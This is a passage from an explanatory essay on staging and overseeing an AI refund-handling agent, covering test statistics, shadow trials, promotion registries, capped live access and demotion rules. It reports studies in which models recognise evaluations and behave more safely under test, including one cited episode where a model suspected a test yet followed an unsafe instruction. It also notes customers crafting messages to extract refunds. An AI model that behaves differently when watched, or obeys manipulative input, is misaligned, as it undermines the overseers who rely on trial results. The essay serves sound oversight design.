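- a payment company that reports an error after accepting the refund

A targeted test is useful only if it separates faulty agents from sound ones. In Kaur's example, a faulty agent fails the test 90% of the time and a sound one fails 10% of the time. One clean result from this test gives about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary tests for a fault with a rate of 0.1%. To find out whether a test is this good, the shop has to try it on an agent with the fault, such as a version with deliberately careless instructions. If that version passes, the test proves little about the real agent. Kaur also warns that 100 attempts by a tester, each building on the last, count as only one trial.

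Even good tests of single steps may not show that an agent is safe if it can keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, where testers start the agent ten times at each step and it never succeeds. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1% over up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only ten attempts. This is a reason to give the agent a fresh environment for each complaint, so that it can't reuse a token it found while handling an earlier one. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the testers' starting points, and the tests can't check this assumption.

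### A registry that promotes agents after five prompts

In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, Kang and Wang (2026) propose that an organisation's list of agents should determine which ones it may use. An agent enters the list as a draft, becomes "approved" if it meets thresholds such as 0.90 for correctness, and becomes "published" after it has kept meeting them and a person has agreed. The design is sensible because nobody can promote an agent without recorded test results.

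The demonstration applied it to six agents that answered questions about invented employment and payroll data. Each agent received five prompts. Four agents with perfect correctness scores were promoted to "published". Five correct answers out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and an agent that is wrong one time in five would get all five right about a third of the time. An agent would need 29 correct answers out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that it is right at least 90% of the time.

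The results table also marks one agent as passing with a correctness of 0.80, despite the threshold of 0.90. A footnote adds only that it passed with the lowest margins. A separate test with longer conversations kept the two agents built on that model from being published. Their helpfulness in that test was 0.22 against a required 0.70, although their scores on single prompts had been above 0.80. This result matters for the shop because customers often reply.

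Kang and Wang present the work as a check of the architecture and do not claim statistical significance. A larger test would have been affordable. They estimate that automatic judging costs $2.10 per agent per month for four rounds of five prompts. At that price, judging four rounds of 300 prompts would cost $126, plus the cost of running the agent.

### A shadow pass over five tasks

Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026), in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, describe a system that splits an overloaded agent into two specialised ones while it is in service. Before the switch, the existing agent (the incumbent) and the proposed replacement (the candidate) both handle the next five tasks. Users see only the incumbent's answers, and a language model judges both. The candidate takes over if

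success(candidate) ≥ success(incumbent)

and it is also either faster or exposes less sensitive data. Otherwise the system discards it and waits before trying again, for 5 minutes at first and up to an hour after repeated rejections.

Comparing the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks is better than testing the candidate alone, because a run of easy tasks helps both equally. But five tasks are too few. Suppose the incumbent fails 10% of the time and the candidate 20%, with independent results. The candidate has a 51% chance of doing at least as well over five tasks. If it is also faster, the system replaces the incumbent with an agent that fails twice as often. Over 100 tasks, the chance of this mistake falls to about 3%. A candidate that does serious damage in one task in 100 has a 95% chance of getting through five tasks without doing any.

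The rule can also let a useless candidate take over when the incumbent is bad. On the paper's coding tasks, the original agent succeeded only 3.3% of the time, so it would fail five times in a row about 84% of the time. A candidate that gave up immediately would then match its zero successes, finish sooner and replace it. Requiring a minimum success rate would prevent this.

Sidik and colleagues concede that a short window may miss some regressions. Their main experiments compared fixed arrangements of agents. In the one full trace they describe, the shadow pass accepted the candidate, which shows that the mechanism runs but not how well it rejects bad candidates. The rule also withholds only the candidate's answers, and the paper's tools were mostly stand-ins that returned prepared results. With real tools, the shop would need to give the candidate its own shadow copy and outbox, or both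 agents might pay the same refund.

### What a shadow trial can't show

Even after thousands of runs, a shadow trial doesn't show how people would react to the agent's work. Suppose the agent refuses a refund for a late parcel. The refusal stays in the outbox, so the customer never reads it and doesn't send an angry reply, dispute the charge with her bank or explain that the parcel held medicine. A reviewer can judge whether the refusal followed the shop's policy but can only guess how she would have reacted.

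Meanwhile a clerk handles her real complaint, and her next message responds to the clerk. If the clerk gave her a refund and the agent refused one, the agent still receives her thanks for the refund. The more the agent's choices differ from the clerks', the less the later messages fit what the agent did. The shop can reduce the mismatch by judging only the agent's first decision on each complaint, but then it learns little about how the agent handles long exchanges.

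Simulated replies may also differ from real ones; for example, every simulated refund may succeed. Staff may also change their habits once the agent is live. Clerks who know that the agent corrects addresses may stop checking them, which would remove a safeguard that was present during the trial.

### When the agent recognises a test

A clean trial record is also weaker evidence if the agent behaves better because it suspects a trial. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that leading models can tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use well above chance.

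The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mention being tested refuse more often and appear safer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites similar findings, but also one study in which adding or removing such mentions changed open-weight models' answers little or not at all.

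*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks where their reasoning was visible, the models seemed to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones. One model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. This doesn't show that suspicion made the model safer, since the tasks that look artificial may also be easier. In one episode, the model described the task in its reasoning as a simulated test where refusing might be correct, but carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

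The effect on the shop's inference depends on how often the agent recognises the trial. Suppose it does so in a share s of runs, independently of their difficulty, and never fails in those. The upper bound on the live failure rate is then the usual bound divided by 1 − s. With 300 clean runs, it rises from 1.0% to 1.2% if s is 19%, and to 10% if s is 90%. If the agent recognises every run, the record places no limit on live failures. The shop can't measure s just by searching for remarks about tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of this ability are barely correlated, so a low score on one isn't reassuring.

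Real complaints and a full copy of the data presumably give the agent fewer clues that it is in a trial than an invented benchmark would. But the trial's safeguards can add obvious ones, such as a reference like TRIAL-0007, a table with the trial's number or an instruction that mentions "the trial". The shop can hide the table from the agent's tools, invent references in the payment company's format and use the same instructions as in live work. If refunds also wait in an outbox during live service, the agent gets the same "waiting" notice in both settings.

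### Limited live access

More shadow runs can't supply the missing reactions, so at some point the shop has to let the agent make real changes. It can do so under limits that keep the damage affordable even if the agent is much worse than the trial suggested:

- It may correct addresses only on orders that the warehouse hasn't packed, and the shop saves the old address.
- It may issue refunds of up to £20, with at most one per order and five a day.
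- It handles one complaint in ten, chosen at random.

If every refund were wrong, the shop would lose at most £100 a day. This limit holds whether or not errors are independent or the agent can recognise a test, as long as the payment program enforces it and the agent can't change it. At five refunds a day, 300 refunds would take 60 days and lose the shop at most £6,000.

Because the agent gets a random selection of complaints, the shop can compare its results with the clerks'. The shop might count returned parcels, disputed payments and customers who write again within two weeks. A run should count as clean only after those two weeks, which is also the observation period after a promotion. Each larger refund limit needs its own evidence, because £200 refunds may involve different products and attract more fraud than £20 refunds.

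*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable arrangement at PayPal, a gateway that controls how staff and programs reach language models. In pilots, enforcement can be set to off, shadow or authoritative. In shadow mode, the gateway evaluates and logs a rule without blocking anyone. Each pilot has an end date, a small number of user groups and a spending cap for each group. Any larger allowance that users obtain expires automatically. More than 12,000 developers used the gateway as of September 2026, so a large organisation can evidently operate such controls. However, they govern access to models and budgets, so they provide no evidence about how safely agents write to data.

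### Moving the agent back down

An agent on live data needs rules for losing that access, and the shop should write them before the first live change. Kang and Wang's registry demotes an agent when its scores fall below a threshold or a better version passes. It also retests any agent without a recent evaluation, after seven days in the demonstration, and a critical failure sends the agent straight back to draft. The shop might adopt these rules:

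| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A payment to the wrong person, or an attempt to reach data outside the task | end live access immediately and return to a shadow copy |
| Four or more wrong corrections in a block of 100 | return corrections to staged previews |
| A new model, prompt or tool | replay old complaints, run a new shadow trial, then restart with the smallest limits |
| No new evaluation for 30 days | let the live permission expire |

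The threshold in the second row allows for chance errors. If the agent's true error rate is 1%, it will make four or more errors in 100 less than 2% of the time. A test with too few prompts would demote good agents by chance. With five prompts per round and a 0.90 threshold, one error fails the round, so an agent that is right 98% of the time would fail about one round in ten.

Demotion also has to take away the agent's ability to write. In one of Kang and Wang's accounts of their registry, other programs can still find a demoted agent, with a warning, and in the other it disappears from their searches. Neither would stop an agent that still held a working credential. The shop should withdraw the live credential and raise the fencing number so that a delayed write fails. It should then review everything the agent has written since its last check.

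### Whether to keep the gate permanently

In GitHub's last step, the agent's writes reach the live system without waiting for a separate promotion. According to GitHub's *gh aw*, the separate jobs described earlier normally still check and apply these "direct" writes.

The best reason to copy this is that customers can attack the agent. The 3/n bound treats complaints as random draws, but an attacker who finds a message that gets a £500 refund will send it again and tell others. Data from a year of honest complaints can't put an upper limit on how often that will work, but a refund cap in the payment program blocks every attempt above it. The gate also limits the damage a faulty model update can do in the hours before anyone notices it.

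The main argument against a permanent gate is that it takes up people's time. At three minutes each, reviewing 1,000 address corrections a day would take 50 hours, and the reviewers would probably start approving by habit. Delay also does harm, because a correct address is useless if it is approved after the parcel has left. Fixed rules avoid most of the delay, but they can't detect an address that is plausible but wrong.

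These objections apply much more to human review of every write than to automatic checks. The shop should keep the automatic checks on all live writes and stop requiring human approval for one kind of write at a time, starting with those it can easily reverse. A person should keep reviewing large refunds as long as a single mistake costs more than the review.

For the rest, reviewers can check a random sample afterward. At 1,000 corrections a day, checking one in 20 takes two and a half hours a day and yields 300 checked writes every six days. If all 300 are right, the shop has a new upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, based on live work by the version of the agent in use that week.
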